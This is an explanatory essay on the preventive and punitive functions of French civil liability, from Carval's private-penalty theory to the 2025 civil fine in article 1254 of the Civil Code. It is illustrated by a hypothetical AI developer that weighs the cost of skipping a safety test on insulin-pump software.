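# The preventive function of French civil liability and its application to AI developers

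## Compensation, punishment and prevention in French civil liability

Civil liability (*responsabilité civile*) is the body of French law that obliges people and companies to make good the harm they cause to others. It is separate from criminal law, under which the state prosecutes and punishes. A victim brings a civil claim, which usually results in a payment that the victim keeps. French lawyers distinguish contractual liability, for harm caused by a badly performed contract, from extra-contractual liability, which corresponds roughly to tort law in English-speaking countries.

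The official purpose of French civil liability is to compensate. Some French scholars argue that it also punishes wrongdoers and prevents harm, and Suzanne Carval's 1995 book is the central work in this line of argument. The argument matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence because AI systems now run equipment that can injure people, and what a developer expects to pay for injuries affects what it will spend to avoid them.

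French civil liability rests on only five articles of the Civil Code, now numbered 1240 to 1244 and almost unchanged since 1804, according to *Rapport d'information* (Bigot and Reichardt, 2020), a French Senate report on reforming this area of law. Judges have developed most of the other rules.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant must prove harm, an event that triggers liability, and a causal link between the two. The usual triggering event is a fault. Under article 1240, anyone whose fault causes harm to another must repair it. Article 1241 extends this duty to negligence and carelessness, so the claimant need not prove that the defendant intended harm. Outside contracts, a fault is the breach of a duty that already existed, such as a duty to take precautions or to inform.

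The harm must be certain, direct and personal to the claimant, but it can be non-financial, such as pain or grief. The causal link fails if something external explains the harm, such as an unforeseeable natural event or the act of a third party. If the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, the defendant may owe less compensation. Parliament can adjust these conditions for a reason of general interest, but as Bigot and Reichardt note, the Constitutional Council held in 1982 that no statute may free a person from all liability for their own faults.

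In some situations the claimant does not have to prove fault. According to the online course of the UNJF, a French-language digital law university, judges applied the ordinary fault articles to accidents caused by objects until the end of the nineteenth century. They then drew from the opening words of what is now article 1242 a general principle that whoever has a thing in their keeping is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. Porchy-Simon, in *L'influence de la doctrine sur la réforme du droit de la responsabilité*, credits the decisive ruling, *Jand'heur* in 1930, partly to the scholars Saleilles and Josserand, who had argued that those who create a risk should bear its cost. Employers are likewise liable for their employees, and a separate chapter of the Code, which begins at article 1245, makes producers liable for defective products. The claimant in a product case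 must prove a defect rather than a fault, but must still prove harm and causation.

### Full compensation, and no more

Once liability is established, the court fixes the damages by the rule of full compensation (*réparation intégrale*). The victim should end up as close as possible to where they would have been without the accident, with neither loss nor profit. Porchy-Simon traces that formula to the jurist René Savatier and finds that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, was using it by 1954. According to the UNJF course on damages, the person liable must compensate for all of the harm and no more.

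Courts enforce the rule that victims must not profit from compensation, even when they are badly injured. In October 2024, the Cour de cassation (2024) ruled on the case of a victim who could no longer do their old job and had won compensation for a total loss of future earnings. The award had no legal basis because the lower court had not found that the victim could never do any other paid work.

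A second consequence, which matters more for deterrence, is that the gravity of the fault does not affect the sum awarded. *Responsabilité civile*, an earlier Senate report (Anziani and Béteille, 2009), described the courts' position as considering only the value of the harm. A company that deliberately cut corners owes the same as one that made an honest mistake if the injury is the same. French courts therefore award no punitive damages, the extra sums that American courts can add to punish a defendant and discourage others.

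An American couple bought a boat from the French builder Fountaine Pajot for about US$826,000, and a Californian court later ordered the company to pay them some US$3.25 million. Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Droit des obligations II*, a set of teaching materials, breaks this down into US$1.39 million for repairs, US$0.4 million for lawyers and US$1.46 million in punitive damages. The French courts refused the couple's request to enforce the judgment. The Cour de cassation approved the refusal because the award was manifestly out of proportion to the loss and to the breach of contract, according to the passage reprinted in a companion handout from Panthéon-Sorbonne.

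The line between compensation and punishment is less sharp in practice than in principle. Some losses, such as damage to a reputation, have no obvious price, and Anziani and Béteille observed that judges can raise the award in such cases, without saying so, when the defendant behaved badly. Judges may also consider the defendant's gains. In June 2024 the Cour de cassation (2024) held that damages assessed by reference to the undue advantage a wrongdoer had obtained were still purely compensation, noting that the assessment could not exceed that advantage.

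### Two ways to prevent harm

Touzain (2024), in *L'efficacité de la responsabilité civile en matière de réparation du préjudice écologique*, lists the functions of civil liability as repairing, preventing, "even" punishing. The word "even" is deliberate, since the orthodox view reserves punishment for criminal law. Compensation addresses what the victim lost, punishment how badly the defendant behaved, and prevention harm that has not yet happened. Viney (2009), in *Quelques propositions de réforme du droit de la responsabilité civile*, criticised as too narrow the way most French lawyers, until the end of the twentieth century, had thought about the effects of liability only in terms of compensation.

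Civil liability can prevent harm without punishing the defendant. Damages that only compensate for a loss still cost the defendant money, and the prospect of paying them deters others by giving them a reason to be careful.

A court can also prevent harm directly, by ordering someone to stop an unlawful activity (*cessation de l'illicite*). In a 1999 passage that Porchy-Simon quotes, the scholar Catherine Thibierge argued for this kind of liability because some new kinds of harm are so grave and irreversible that compensating for them afterwards loses its meaning. Touzain reports that the idea has made the most progress in environmental law, though judges had long been stopping nuisances between neighbours and granting such orders in urgent proceedings. He also describes a halfway measure in environmental cases, in which a person pays to contain a danger and then recovers the expense from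 whoever created it, though this only helps claimants who can afford to pay first.

Orders to cease have two limits. Viney points out that they concern only the future, so the wrongdoer keeps whatever they earned from the unlawful activity before the order. Someone also has to know about the danger in time. A hidden flaw in software may come to light only when it injures people, and in that case only deterrence could have helped prevent those injuries.

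### The price of skipping a safety test

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls medical devices in people's homes, such as insulin pumps. Before launch, it can run a safety test that costs €2 million. Without the test, there is a 10% chance that the system will injure many users, causing €50 million in total losses. For simplicity, assume that the test would remove this risk entirely.

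If B is the cost of the precaution, p the probability of the accident and L the loss, the expected loss is p × L, here 10% of €50 million, or €5 million. A single launch causes a loss of either zero or €50 million, but the expected loss is the right figure to compare with the cost of the test. Since B is smaller than p × L, the test is worth running.

If the company has to pay for all the harm, its own expected liability is also €5 million, so it will run the test out of self-interest, without any judge having to punish it. Full compensation would also lead a company facing the same risk to decline a test that cost €6 million, which would be the right decision if money can measure the injuries. This calculation describes what the company has reason to do once it knows what it is likely to pay. French judges decide fault differently, by asking whether the defendant breached a duty.

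This reasoning assumes that victims recover their full loss. If the company pays only a share q of that loss, it will compare B with q × p × L.

| Share of the loss the company pays (q) | Expected damages (q × p × L) | Cheaper course for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | €5 million | Run the test |
| 40% | €2 million | No difference |
| 20% | €1 million | Skip the test |

At 20%, skipping the test saves the company €1 million on average. In nine launches out of ten nothing happens and the company is €2 million better off, while in the tenth it pays €10 million in damages and ends up €8 million worse off. Its users bear an expected uncompensated loss of €4 million. The test is as worthwhile as before, but the company now has a financial reason not to run it.

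This calculation leaves out lost sales, regulators' fines and liability insurance, any of which could change the company's decision. Concern for its reputation might also change it. Two consumer associations told Anziani and Béteille that publishing a judgment against a company could be more effective than punitive damages.

### Why victims recover only part of the loss

The rule of full compensation sets q at 100% for a victim who sues, wins and collects. Many victims never get that far.

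Some losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. The standard French example is a mobile phone operator that overcharges each customer by a few cents, on hundreds of thousands or even millions of bills. Anziani and Béteille found that in consumer disputes the cost of going to court often exceeds the damages available, sometimes greatly, and that even a successful claimant can lose money overall because the winner usually pays to enforce the judgment. Medical devices can cause more serious harm than overbilling, but a slightly faulty pump may give most of its users no more than a bad night and a visit to the doctor. Those losses also count towards the €50 million.

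Proof is a separate obstacle, and it can defeat people with large losses. A diabetic patient who collapses has to show that the pump, not the illness, was responsible, and a patient who never suspects the pump will not sue at all. Touzain remarks that a right one cannot prove is as good as no right. He was writing about pollution, but he notes that lawyers often compare pollution cases with litigation over medicines, because the science of causation may be uncertain in both. Judges sometimes help claimants by inferring causation from the circumstances, and when the harm must have come from one of a few companies, they have occasionally held all of them liable. EU law's rules of proof for AI products also affect q.

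A defendant can also run out of money. If the company in the example has only €10 million, it can pay at most a fifth of a €50 million loss, however many of its users win in court, and this alone lowers q to 20%. q would also fall to 20% if victims with half of the losses sued and those who won accounted for two fifths of the amount claimed. A French court cannot make up the difference by awarding more in the successful cases, because each award is limited to that claimant's own loss.

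### Profitable fault

French lawyers call the resulting problem *faute lucrative*, or profitable fault. Viney defines it as a fault that still benefits the person who committed it after they have compensated for the harm. One of her examples is a business that ignores safety rules because obeying them would cost more than the compensation its victims are likely to claim. In the notation above, the business's fault is profitable when q × p × L is less than B.

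The same label also covers a different situation, in which the wrongdoer profits even after compensating the victim in full. Anziani and Béteille give the example of a counterfeiter whose factory is bigger than the patent owner's. The owner's loss is limited to what the owner could have made and sold, so the counterfeiter can pay for all of it and still make a profit. Skipping the safety test, by contrast, is profitable because the company doesn't bear part of the loss. If every injured user recovered in full, skipping the test would cost the company an average of €3 million more than running it.

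Bigot and Reichardt's definition also requires the fault to be deliberate and committed for a gain or a saving. A company that calculates that it would gain by dropping the test, and drops it for that reason, fits the definition. If it merely forgot the test, it would save the same €2 million and owe the same damages, but it would only have been negligent. The two cases can look identical from the outside. Viney expected the intention to be hard to prove, and thought that courts might come to presume it in lines of business that lend themselves to this kind of calculation.

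## The theory of the private penalty and its critics

A private penalty (*peine privée*) is a civil sanction that punishes the wrongdoer instead of only repairing the loss. The idea is older than the rule of full compensation. Rouvière (2020) points out in *Le pouvoir répressif du juge civil* that Roman victims of robbery, violence or wrongful damage to property could sue for a penalty as well as for repair, and that criminal trials became a separate institution only after a long evolution. European lawyers are uneasy about reversing that separation. Koziol (2008) observed that punitive damages recall ancient legal systems that did not strictly separate penalty from compensation.

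Louis Hugueney wrote a 1904 thesis on the idea of the private penalty in contemporary law. Boris Starck gave the idea a larger place in his 1947 thesis, which treated guarantee and private penalty as the two functions of civil liability. In his account, people have a right to the safety of their bodies and property, and the guarantee requires anyone who infringes that right to pay, even without fault. The private penalty applies when the defendant is at fault, because bad behaviour deserves a sanction. Starck compared the idea to a phoenix, which "dies only to be born again", in a passage quoted by Rowan in *Punishment and Private Law*.

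### Carval's argument

Suzanne Carval defended *La responsabilité civile dans sa fonction de peine privée* as a thesis at the University of Paris 1 in 1993. The legal publisher LGDJ published it as a book in 1995, with a preface by Viney.

The first is that judges already punish under the name of compensation. Carval's evidence includes cases on personality rights, which protect privacy, reputation and control over one's image. *As grandes empresas, o cidadão e a função punitiva do dano moral*, a Brazilian article by Sousa and Kfouri Neto based on this part of the book, explains that judges react so strongly in these cases because the defendants usually intrude on purpose, often for money, and with equipment such as telephoto lenses or listening devices. Judges raise the damages accordingly.

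Punishment also appears in remedies other than damages. Judges often order a magazine to publish the judgment against it at its own expense. After a libel, this helps to restore the victim's reputation, but after an invasion of privacy it sends more readers to the offending article, so it makes little sense as repair. Judges can also impose an *astreinte*, which Rowan calls unequivocally punitive. This is a sum that grows for every day or week that a party disobeys a court order, and it goes to the other party.

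Later authors found more examples. After the *Erika* oil spill of 1999, a Paris court ordered the oil company Total to pay a bird protection association €100,000 for non-financial harm, an award that Rowan describes as hardly disguised punishment. In *Responsabilité civile et rupture du couple*, Ducrocq Pauwels (2013) says that the damages courts award when couples separate are private penalties. Rouvière asks whether damages for the moral suffering of a person in a vegetative state are not primarily a sanction.

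All of this evidence is indirect. The Cour de cassation lets lower courts set the amount of damages for non-financial harm and does not interfere as long as their judgments show no intention to punish, so a judge who does want to punish has good reason not to state that aim.

Carval's second premise is that some wrongs escape criminal law and that damages equal to the loss do not deter them. Spying on someone with the naked eye, for example, is not an offence. Even when an offence exists, penalties are often light, and most victims prefer a civil claim, which can be quicker and brings them money. Carval also argues that private penalties could enforce decent business conduct in competition and consumer law.

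The case of Yves Saint Laurent's perfume "Champagne", recounted by Rowan, is an example of what Carval had in mind. In 1993 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the name infringed the rights of the wine's producers. It ordered the company to withdraw the perfume and pay 150,000 francs, but shops had already sold out. Sales had brought in 200 million francs in the first three months, helped by publicity from the trial. Such cases show that profitable wrongs exist, but Rowan notes that nobody has studied empirically how often they occur or in which areas.

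Carval concludes that civil liability should punish openly and under rules of its own, which is also the third premise. Viney reports that these rules include proportionate sums, a fair trial for the defendant, and the principle of legality, under which a text must define punishable conduct in advance. Viney agrees that the present concealment of punishment is unhealthy, because it exposes defendants to arbitrary and unequal treatment.

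### Taking back the gain or adding a penalty

Viney nevertheless thinks that lawyers confuse two sanctions, one that takes away the wrongdoer's profit and one that punishes, which should depend on the gravity of the fault and the defendant's means. Viney considers taking away the profit the more useful reform, since criminal, disciplinary or administrative sanctions already cover most very serious faults. French law had already moved in this direction for counterfeiting, where a 2007 statute lets courts take the infringer's profits into account.

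The case of Margnat, a wine producer, suits this remedy well. Over four years, Margnat sold 200 million bottles that each contained 1.5 centilitres less than the labelled volume. Viney puts the illicit profit at 14 million francs, or about 7 centimes a bottle. In 1979 the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence awarded 20,000 francs in damages. Confiscating the 14 million would have removed all that Margnat gained by underfilling the bottles.

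Taking back the profit would not work so well against the company that skips the €2 million safety test and expects to pay €1 million in damages because its victims recover only 20% of the loss. Suppose that after an accident the court also takes back the €2 million saved. Only one launch in ten leads to an accident, so this adds €0.2 million to the expected cost of skipping the test. Skipping it is still €0.8 million cheaper than running it. Margnat made its profit on every bottle, and anyone with a measuring jug could have detected it, whereas the skipped test comes to light only when something goes wrong.

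A penalty can make up the difference if it exceeds the gain. Keeping B, p, L and q from the earlier calculation, and writing r for the probability that a court imposes the penalty after an accident, the break-even penalty S is:

S = (B − q × p × L) / (p × r)

If the court always imposes the penalty, S is €10 million, five times what the company saved. If claimants can prove the necessary fault only half the time, S doubles to €20 million. This is a problem for Carval's requirement of proportionality, because a sum that looks excessive beside the saving may be the smallest one that deters. And if q is low because the company has only €10 million, a penalty adds nothing to deterrence and has to come out of the same money as the victims' compensation.

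### Acting before the harm

Carval's penalty prevents harm by punishing someone who has already done wrong, which deters others. A 2016 session of *Flexibles notions*, a seminar series at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas, with Carval on one of its panels, accordingly grouped punishment with repair as a "retrospective" function of liability. Other scholars wanted liability to apply earlier.

Catherine Thibierge disagrees with Carval that liability requires a blameworthy act, arguing that the threat of grave and irreversible harm can be enough, even if nobody has yet suffered such harm and the defendant's motives are innocent.

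In a 2005 book on the precautionary principle in civil liability, Mathilde Boutonnet extended this reasoning to risks that science has not confirmed. She is concerned with people who act before anyone knows how dangerous the activity is, whereas Carval's typical wrongdoer knows what they are doing and expects to gain from it.

Cyril Sintez defended a thesis on the "preventive sanction" in 2009, jointly at Montreal and the Université d'Orléans, and published it as *La sanction préventive en droit de la responsabilité civile* (2011). Like Carval, he uses the term "sanction", but he separates it from both punishment and compensation for past harm. He therefore treats an order to stop or to take precautions as a sanction in itself.

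The *astreinte* combines the two approaches, and Carval considers it especially well suited to enforcing preventive orders that judges hesitate to make. A judge who learned before launch that the company had skipped the test could order it to run the test, with an *astreinte* of €50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The judge could do this without finding that the company had acted out of greed and without waiting for an injury. After 40 days of disobedience, the penalty would equal the cost of the test.

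### Punishment without the safeguards of criminal law

Critics object that private penalties let civil courts punish without the protections of a criminal trial. A criminal court can convict only for an offence already defined in written law. Civil fault is open-ended, so a company could be punished for breaching a duty that a judge first stated in that case.

Carval would answer the objection by building the protections into the civil sanction. Viney agrees, and considers that a true private penalty counts as a criminal matter under the European Convention on Human Rights, which would bring in its guarantees of a fair trial and of no punishment without law. Rouvière disputes the assumption behind the objection, arguing that criminal courts have no natural monopoly on punishment. French civil judges already impose fines, for example up to 5% of turnover for restrictive commercial practices.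 Rouvière sees a scale that runs from compensation for purely private interests, through civil sanctions where the public interest is stronger, to criminal penalties for the gravest cases. Unlike Viney, he thinks that civil fines would largely not count as criminal matters under the Convention.

Carval's answer meets the objection but weakens the second premise. Civil liability was attractive partly because it could reach wrongs that criminal lawmakers had not foreseen. The more precisely a text has to define the punishable conduct, the more of those wrongs go unpunished. Viney accepts some of this loss, and would allow lawmakers to confine strictly punitive damages to certain activities while letting courts take back illicit profits in any field.

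### Who should receive the money

If damages exceed the loss, the victim ends up better off than before the wrong. According to Conflict of Laws, a website on private international law, a French court cited this windfall as one reason for refusing to enforce a Californian award of punitive damages. In a dispute between competitors, the windfall would also give the claimant an advantage over other firms.

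The Cour de cassation does not treat punitive damages as unacceptable in themselves. In the Fountaine Pajot boat case, it held that French courts could in principle enforce foreign punitive awards unless they were disproportionate (Cuniberti, 2010, *French Supreme Court Rules on Punitive Damages*). The academic Durry had earlier summarised the French position as "three times No! But...", a remark that opens *Punitive Damages and French Public Policy*.

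Viney replies that legal costs absorb some of the plaintiff's windfall, and that a counterfeiter's profit may properly go to the owner of the right if it came entirely at the owner's expense. Where other people suffered too, part of the money can go to the Treasury or to a fund. Carval also discusses payments to charity, which the Paris court of first instance accepted, though other courts were more reluctant. The Supreme Court of California approved a more unusual solution in 1967, after a Los Angeles taxi company had overcharged its passengers. The company had to cut its fares by the same amount for the same length of time, on the theory that most of the passengers were regular customers.

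Paying the whole penalty to someone other than the claimant prevents a windfall, but claimants may then not try to prove that a company made a deliberate calculation, because the proof is expensive and they gain nothing from it. Claimants probably need to receive some windfall for the evidence to reach court.

### Insurance

According to Rouvière, even ordinary compensation punished defendants in the nineteenth century, because they had no insurance and damages could ruin them. Today an insurer often pays. Suppose the company in the example is fully insured and pays the same premium whether or not it runs the test. Skipping the test then saves it €2 million at no cost, even if every injured user is fully compensated.

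Insurers can restore the incentive to test by charging more for an untested system or refusing to cover it. But they have to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, which may be difficult with a new technology.

The legal reply is to make the penalty uninsurable. Rowan notes that this is already the rule for the *astreinte*, and that a party cannot claim on its insurance for deliberately breaking a contract either. If insurance covers all the compensation at a flat premium, all the deterrence must come from the uninsurable penalty, which would need to reach €20 million even if courts imposed it after every accident. Viney would also bar insurance for penalties but would allow it for orders to give back illicit profits. That is hard to reconcile with prevention, since the company could then keep its saving while paying only a premium.

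### Does liability change behaviour?

Everything so far assumes that people and companies respond to the prospect of paying. *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) tested this assumption in a survey experiment with more than 700 first-year law students in the United States. The students read short scenarios and rated how likely they would be to do something risky. Each student received one of four randomly assigned versions, which differed only in the legal rules that applied. The threat of criminal sanctions made a large and statistically significant difference to the answers, but the threat of tort liability did not.

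This result is a problem for anyone who relies on compensation to deter, but less of a problem for Carval, who thought that compensation was not enough. It does not show that private penalties would work, because criminal sanctions carry stigma and possibly prison, while a civil penalty may feel more like a large bill. The students were also individuals answering hypothetical questions, whereas a company can ask its lawyers and insurers to price a risk.

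Studies of American hospitals come closer to that situation, and they disagree about safety. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over their treatment. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care when patients could not sue, with no measurable worsening in the patients' health. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black found that patient safety gradually declined in five states that capped damages for non-financial harm between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that had not introduced caps. Together, these studies suggest that organisations respond to liability, though not always by becoming safer. Neither study examined French courts or tested a penalty of the kind Carval proposed.

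### Applying the theory to an AI developer

Carval's book does not discuss AI. Applying its premises to a company that releases a model to millions of users extends the theory, and some of the premises hold better than others.

The premise that judges punish under the name of compensation is most plausible when a model damages someone's reputation or privacy, for example by inventing a criminal record for a named person. Judges have fairly wide discretion in valuing such harm. They have less discretion with the injured users of an insulin pump because, as Viney explains, courts tend to follow unofficial scales when they value pain and disability. In either case, an unstated increase in one person's damages will hardly influence a company whose decision affected millions.

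The claim that ordinary damages fail to deter is strongest when small losses are spread over many people, as with Margnat's bottles. If a faulty AI assistant costs 5 million users €2 each, the total loss is €10 million, but if one user in 10,000 sues and wins, the company pays only €1,000. The argument that criminal law leaves a gap is weaker for serious injuries, since French law already punishes negligent injury and homicide. The case for a private penalty for such injuries has to rest on the difficulty of proving what the system did and on the leniency of the criminal sanctions.

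Competitors may enforce the rules better than victims do. Since February 2020, the Cour de cassation has allowed damages for unfair competition to reflect what a company gained by ignoring a regulation that its rivals paid to obey, adjusted for each party's volume of business. If a regulation required the safety test, a rival that had run it could sue without waiting for anyone to be injured. An award of €1 million, half of what the company saved by skipping the test, would add to the €1 million in expected damages and cancel the saving, provided the rival was sure to find out and win. Rouvière thinks that businesses have more to fear from a disgruntled competitor than from a prosecutor.

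Open punishment suits a developer that worked out what a test would cost and dropped it to save money, particularly if internal documents record the decision. But one such decision can injure thousands of users separately, and if each of them could ask for a penalty, the total would soon bear no relation to the fault. Viney's proposal for mass harm would avoid this by having a single judgment take the illicit profit, which could then go to a fund.

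The theory has much less to offer when a developer runs the usual tests and releases a model whose dangers nobody yet understands, because there is no cynical calculation to punish. Boutonnet's precautionary approach addresses that kind of uncertainty, but a court order has to come in time. A judge can make a company switch off a model that runs on its own servers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the order will not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

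## From the reform projects to the civil fine of 2025

Ten years after Carval's book, a penalty for profitable fault appeared in a draft of the Civil Code, the *Avant-projet de réforme du droit des obligations* (Catala, Cornu and colleagues, 2005). Pierre Catala, an emeritus professor in Paris, had brought together 37 academics and retired judges to modernise the law of obligations. Viney and Durry led the team of six responsible for civil liability. Their article 1371 would have let judges add punitive damages to compensation after a manifestly deliberate fault, in particular a profitable one. The victim would have received the punitive damages, but the judge could send part of them to the Treasury. The draft set no ceiling on these damages and prohibited insurance against them.

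A victim whose own fault contributed to an accident may recover less. The team also regarded this reduction as a private penalty, and would therefore not have applied it to victims who could not understand what they were doing. Article 1344 would have let people recover what they reasonably spent to avert imminent harm.

In 2011, a second group, led by François Terré, proposed that when a fault was intentional and profitable, the judge could award the victim the wrongdoer's profit instead of compensation for the loss. Insurance could not cover the part that exceeded ordinary damages. This would have worked against Margnat and its underfilled bottles, but not against the company that skips the €2 million safety test. After an accident, that company owes €10 million in damages, so its victims would have no reason to claim the €2 million it saved.

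The Justice Ministry drew on both drafts, according to its *Présentation du projet de réforme du droit de la responsabilité civile* (2017), and consulted the public in 2016. The resulting *Projet de réforme de la responsabilité civile* (2017) separated prevention from punishment. Article 1266 let a judge order reasonable measures to prevent harm or stop an unlawful disturbance, even if the claimant had not yet suffered a loss. Article 1266-1 replaced punitive damages with a civil fine for anyone who deliberately committed a fault to obtain a gain or a saving. Both articles applied only outside contract. The victim could ask for the fine but would not receive it, which removed the windfall that critics of punitive damages disliked.

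Bigot and Reichardt noted in their 2020 report for the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, that the project had met resistance. A bill filed in the Sénat that July was based on the ministry's text but kept only what could go into the Code quickly, and it left out the civil fine. Parliament has not enacted any of these versions of the general reform.

| Text | Who receives the money | Ceiling for a company | Insurance |
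| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catala draft, 2005 | Victim, with a possible share for the Treasury | None | Forbidden |
| Terré draft, 2011 | Victim | The profit made | Forbidden above ordinary damages |
| Ministry's project, 2017 | A compensation fund or, failing that, the Treasury | Ten times the profit, or 5% of French turnover if higher | Forbidden |
| Senate bill, 2020 | No civil fine | – | – |
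| Group-action bill, first version | Treasury | 5% of French turnover | Forbidden |
| Group-action bill, as the Assembly passed it in 2023 | Treasury | 3% of average annual turnover | Forbidden |
| Article 1254, 2025 | A fund for group actions | Five times the profit | Forbidden |

### A fine inside a bill about procedure

The fine reappeared in a bill on group actions, in which an association sues on behalf of many people harmed by the same breach. France had allowed such actions since 2014, at first only in consumer disputes, but the results had been disappointing. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 counted 32 actions, of which six had succeeded. Laurence Vichnievsky and Philippe Gosselin, the two members of the National Assembly who had led the inquiry, then proposed a single procedure for all fields.

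Lawmakers added the civil fine because victims have to opt in to a French group action, and few do. The share of the loss that the company pays, q, is therefore low, so the company can lose the case and still pay less than it gained.

The Assembly's president asked for the opinion of the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on draft laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2023) expressed "strong reservations" about the fine. Under the first version of the bill, a company risked the fine only if its victims chose a group action over other kinds of lawsuit, which could violate equality before the courts. The bill also did not define the punishable breach precisely. Finally, a company might have to pay the fine on top of criminal and administrative penalties for the same facts, which French law had so far allowed only in well-defined fields such as tax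 and competition.

Viney and Rouvière had disagreed about whether a civil fine counts as punishment in the constitutional sense. The Conseil d'Etat agreed with Viney that it does, so the fine had to meet the requirements of necessity, proportionality and legality. However, it did not regard the fine as punitive damages, because the victim would not receive the money.

*Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Vichnievsky and Gosselin, 2023) explains that the Assembly's law committee moved the fine into the Civil Code so that it would apply in every kind of lawsuit, and limited it to faults that harm several people. The committee also removed victims' right to request the fine, and expected courts to impose it rarely. The Assembly passed the bill on 8 March 2023.

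The Senate's law committee then deleted the fine. According to the Senate's *Régime juridique des actions de groupe* (2024), the committee thought the reservations still applied despite the changes, and found no consensus for the fine among academics, practitioners or businesses. It also pointed out that the EU directive on representative actions, which the bill was meant to implement, did not require one.

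The fine nevertheless became law the following year, as part of a broad statute adapting French law to EU rules. Article 16 of the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025) reformed group actions and added article 1254 to the Civil Code. The final text answers the objection about equality and limits the total when several fines apply. It answers the objection about precision less fully, because the fine can still apply to a breach of any legal or contractual duty connected with a professional activity.

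### The conditions of article 1254

A court must first find the defendant liable for such a breach. The defendant must also have deliberately committed a fault to obtain an undue gain or saving, and the breach must have harmed several people or companies in a similar situation. Even then, the judge may decline to impose a fine, and must give specific reasons for imposing one.

The judge can impose the fine only at the request of the public prosecutor or, in the administrative courts, the Government. Victims can neither ask for the fine nor receive any of it, so they have little reason to pay for proof that the fault was deliberate. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 1 août 2025* (2025) reminds courts that they can send a case file to the prosecutor, but this helps only if the file already contains such proof. Associations that bring group actions have slightly more reason to look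 for this evidence, because the fine goes to a fund that will finance such actions.

The fine must be proportionate to the gravity of the fault and to the profit. It cannot exceed twice the profit for an individual or five times the profit for a legal person, such as a company. If the same facts also expose the defendant to a criminal or administrative fine, the combined fines cannot exceed the highest legal maximum. Suppose the civil fine could reach €10 million and a regulator could impose up to €15 million for the same conduct. If the regulator has already imposed €12 million, the court can add only €3 million.

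Article 1254 applies only if the event that triggered liability came after the law's publication on 2 May 2025. A company that launched an untested product in April 2025 probably escapes the fine even if the product injures people years later. In August 2025 the Ministère de la Justice told courts that they could already impose the fine, but that the state could not collect it until further legislation created the fund.

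### Four developers

Imagine four companies that sell the software for an insulin pump, each of which is liable for injuries that the software caused.

The first developer overlooked a flaw that competent engineers would have found. It was negligent and owes full compensation, but it did not commit a fault deliberately, so article 1254 does not apply.

The second company's engineers reported the flaw, and its managers shipped the software anyway because a repair would have cost too much. The fine is meant for this conduct if the flaw injured several users. The prosecutor still has to prove what the managers knew and why they went ahead, probably from emails, test reports and budget papers. The saving must also be "undue". Vichnievsky and Gosselin describe a saving as cutting spending by not paying for something owed, which plainly covers skipping a test that regulations require. Skipping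 a test that is merely good practice is a harder case, because the prosecutor would first have to show that the omission breached a legal or contractual duty.

The third company dropped a further test because it sincerely but wrongly believed that its existing safeguards were good enough. The decision was deliberate and saved money, but the company did not knowingly commit a fault, which Vichnievsky and Gosselin say the word "deliberately" requires. The company should therefore escape the fine, although a court may still find it negligent. This kind of case is likely to be the most contested in AI, where experts often disagree about how much testing is enough. The knowledge requirement also gives a cynical company a reason not to investigate, since a manager who never commissions a report that might reveal a danger can later claim to have been sincere. Article 1254 contains no rule on deliberate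 ignorance, so judges will have to decide when it amounts to knowledge.

The fourth company made the same decision as the second, for the same reason, but its software injured only one person. That injury alone cannot justify the fine, however serious it is, because article 1254 requires harm to several people. The harm need not be physical, so if other users had to replace the same faulty pump at their own expense, the prosecutor could argue that they were in a similar situation to the injured person. If nobody else was harmed, the fourth company escapes the fine only because its software happened to injure one person instead of several.

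### What the cap does to the incentive

For the company that saves €2 million by skipping the test, the cap appears to be €10 million, assuming that a saving counts as "profit". Article 1254 mentions both gains and savings when it defines the fault, but only the "profit made" when it sets the cap. The broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise the cap would be zero for someone who had only saved money, and the reference to savings would be pointless. But a defendant could argue that courts should read a punitive text narrowly.

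A second argument for a cap of zero is harder to answer. After an accident, the company pays €10 million in damages, which leaves it €8 million worse off than if it had run the test. If "profit" means what remains after compensation, the company made none. A court could avoid this result by measuring the profit before damages, but the wording leaves both readings open.

If the court accepts the higher figure and always imposes the maximum, the fine just reaches the company's break-even penalty of €10 million. The expected fine of €1 million and expected damages of €1 million then equal the €2 million cost of the test. If the prosecutor obtains the maximum after only half of all accidents, the company saves an expected €0.5 million by skipping the test.

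A company's fine is capped at five times its gain, so the expected fine can exceed the gain only if the probability of having to pay it is greater than one in five. For an individual, whose fine is capped at twice the gain, the probability must be greater than one in two. Damages add to the deterrent, but the fine is most needed when damages are small.

In the example, s cannot exceed 10%, so the expected fine cannot take more than half of the gain. This limit matters when skipping a test also lets a company launch before its competitors. If the earlier launch brings in an extra €3 million, the total gain is €5 million and the cap rises to €25 million. The expected fine is then at most €2.5 million, and after €1 million of expected damages the company still keeps at least €1.5 million.

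The ministry's 2017 project would have created a stronger incentive to run the test. Its cap of ten times the profit would have allowed a €20 million fine for the €2 million saving, and more for a company with over €400 million in French turnover. At the same 10% risk, the maximum fine and the damages would have come to an expected €3 million, making the test the cheaper choice. A turnover cap also means the court doesn't have to calculate the profit, although it does little to deter a young developer with hardly any sales in France.

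The ban on insuring the fine helps, but the cap is half the €20 million needed to deter a company whose insurer pays all the compensation at a flat premium.

### Orders to stop, and group actions for compensation

Parliament did not enact article 1266, so France still has no general article on orders to cease like the one the ministry proposed. But the 2025 law made such orders available in group actions in nearly every field. Health is a partial exception. When the breach concerns the Public Health Code, a group action can target only the makers and suppliers of listed health products, or professionals who use them. The list includes medical devices, so the insulin pump is covered.

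An association that seeks only an order to cease must prove the breach, but not harm, negligence or intent. The judge then orders the company to end the breach and take all useful measures within a deadline, and can appoint a third party to help. A judge can also order provisional measures before the trial ends, to prevent imminent harm.

More claimants can bring this action than can sue for compensation. Approved associations can bring both actions, but a non-profit association without approval can seek an order if it has been registered and publicly active for two years and defends the interests at stake. The public prosecutor can also bring it. If the judge adds an *astreinte*, a penalty for each day of disobedience, the money is supposed to go to the fund for group actions instead of the claimant.

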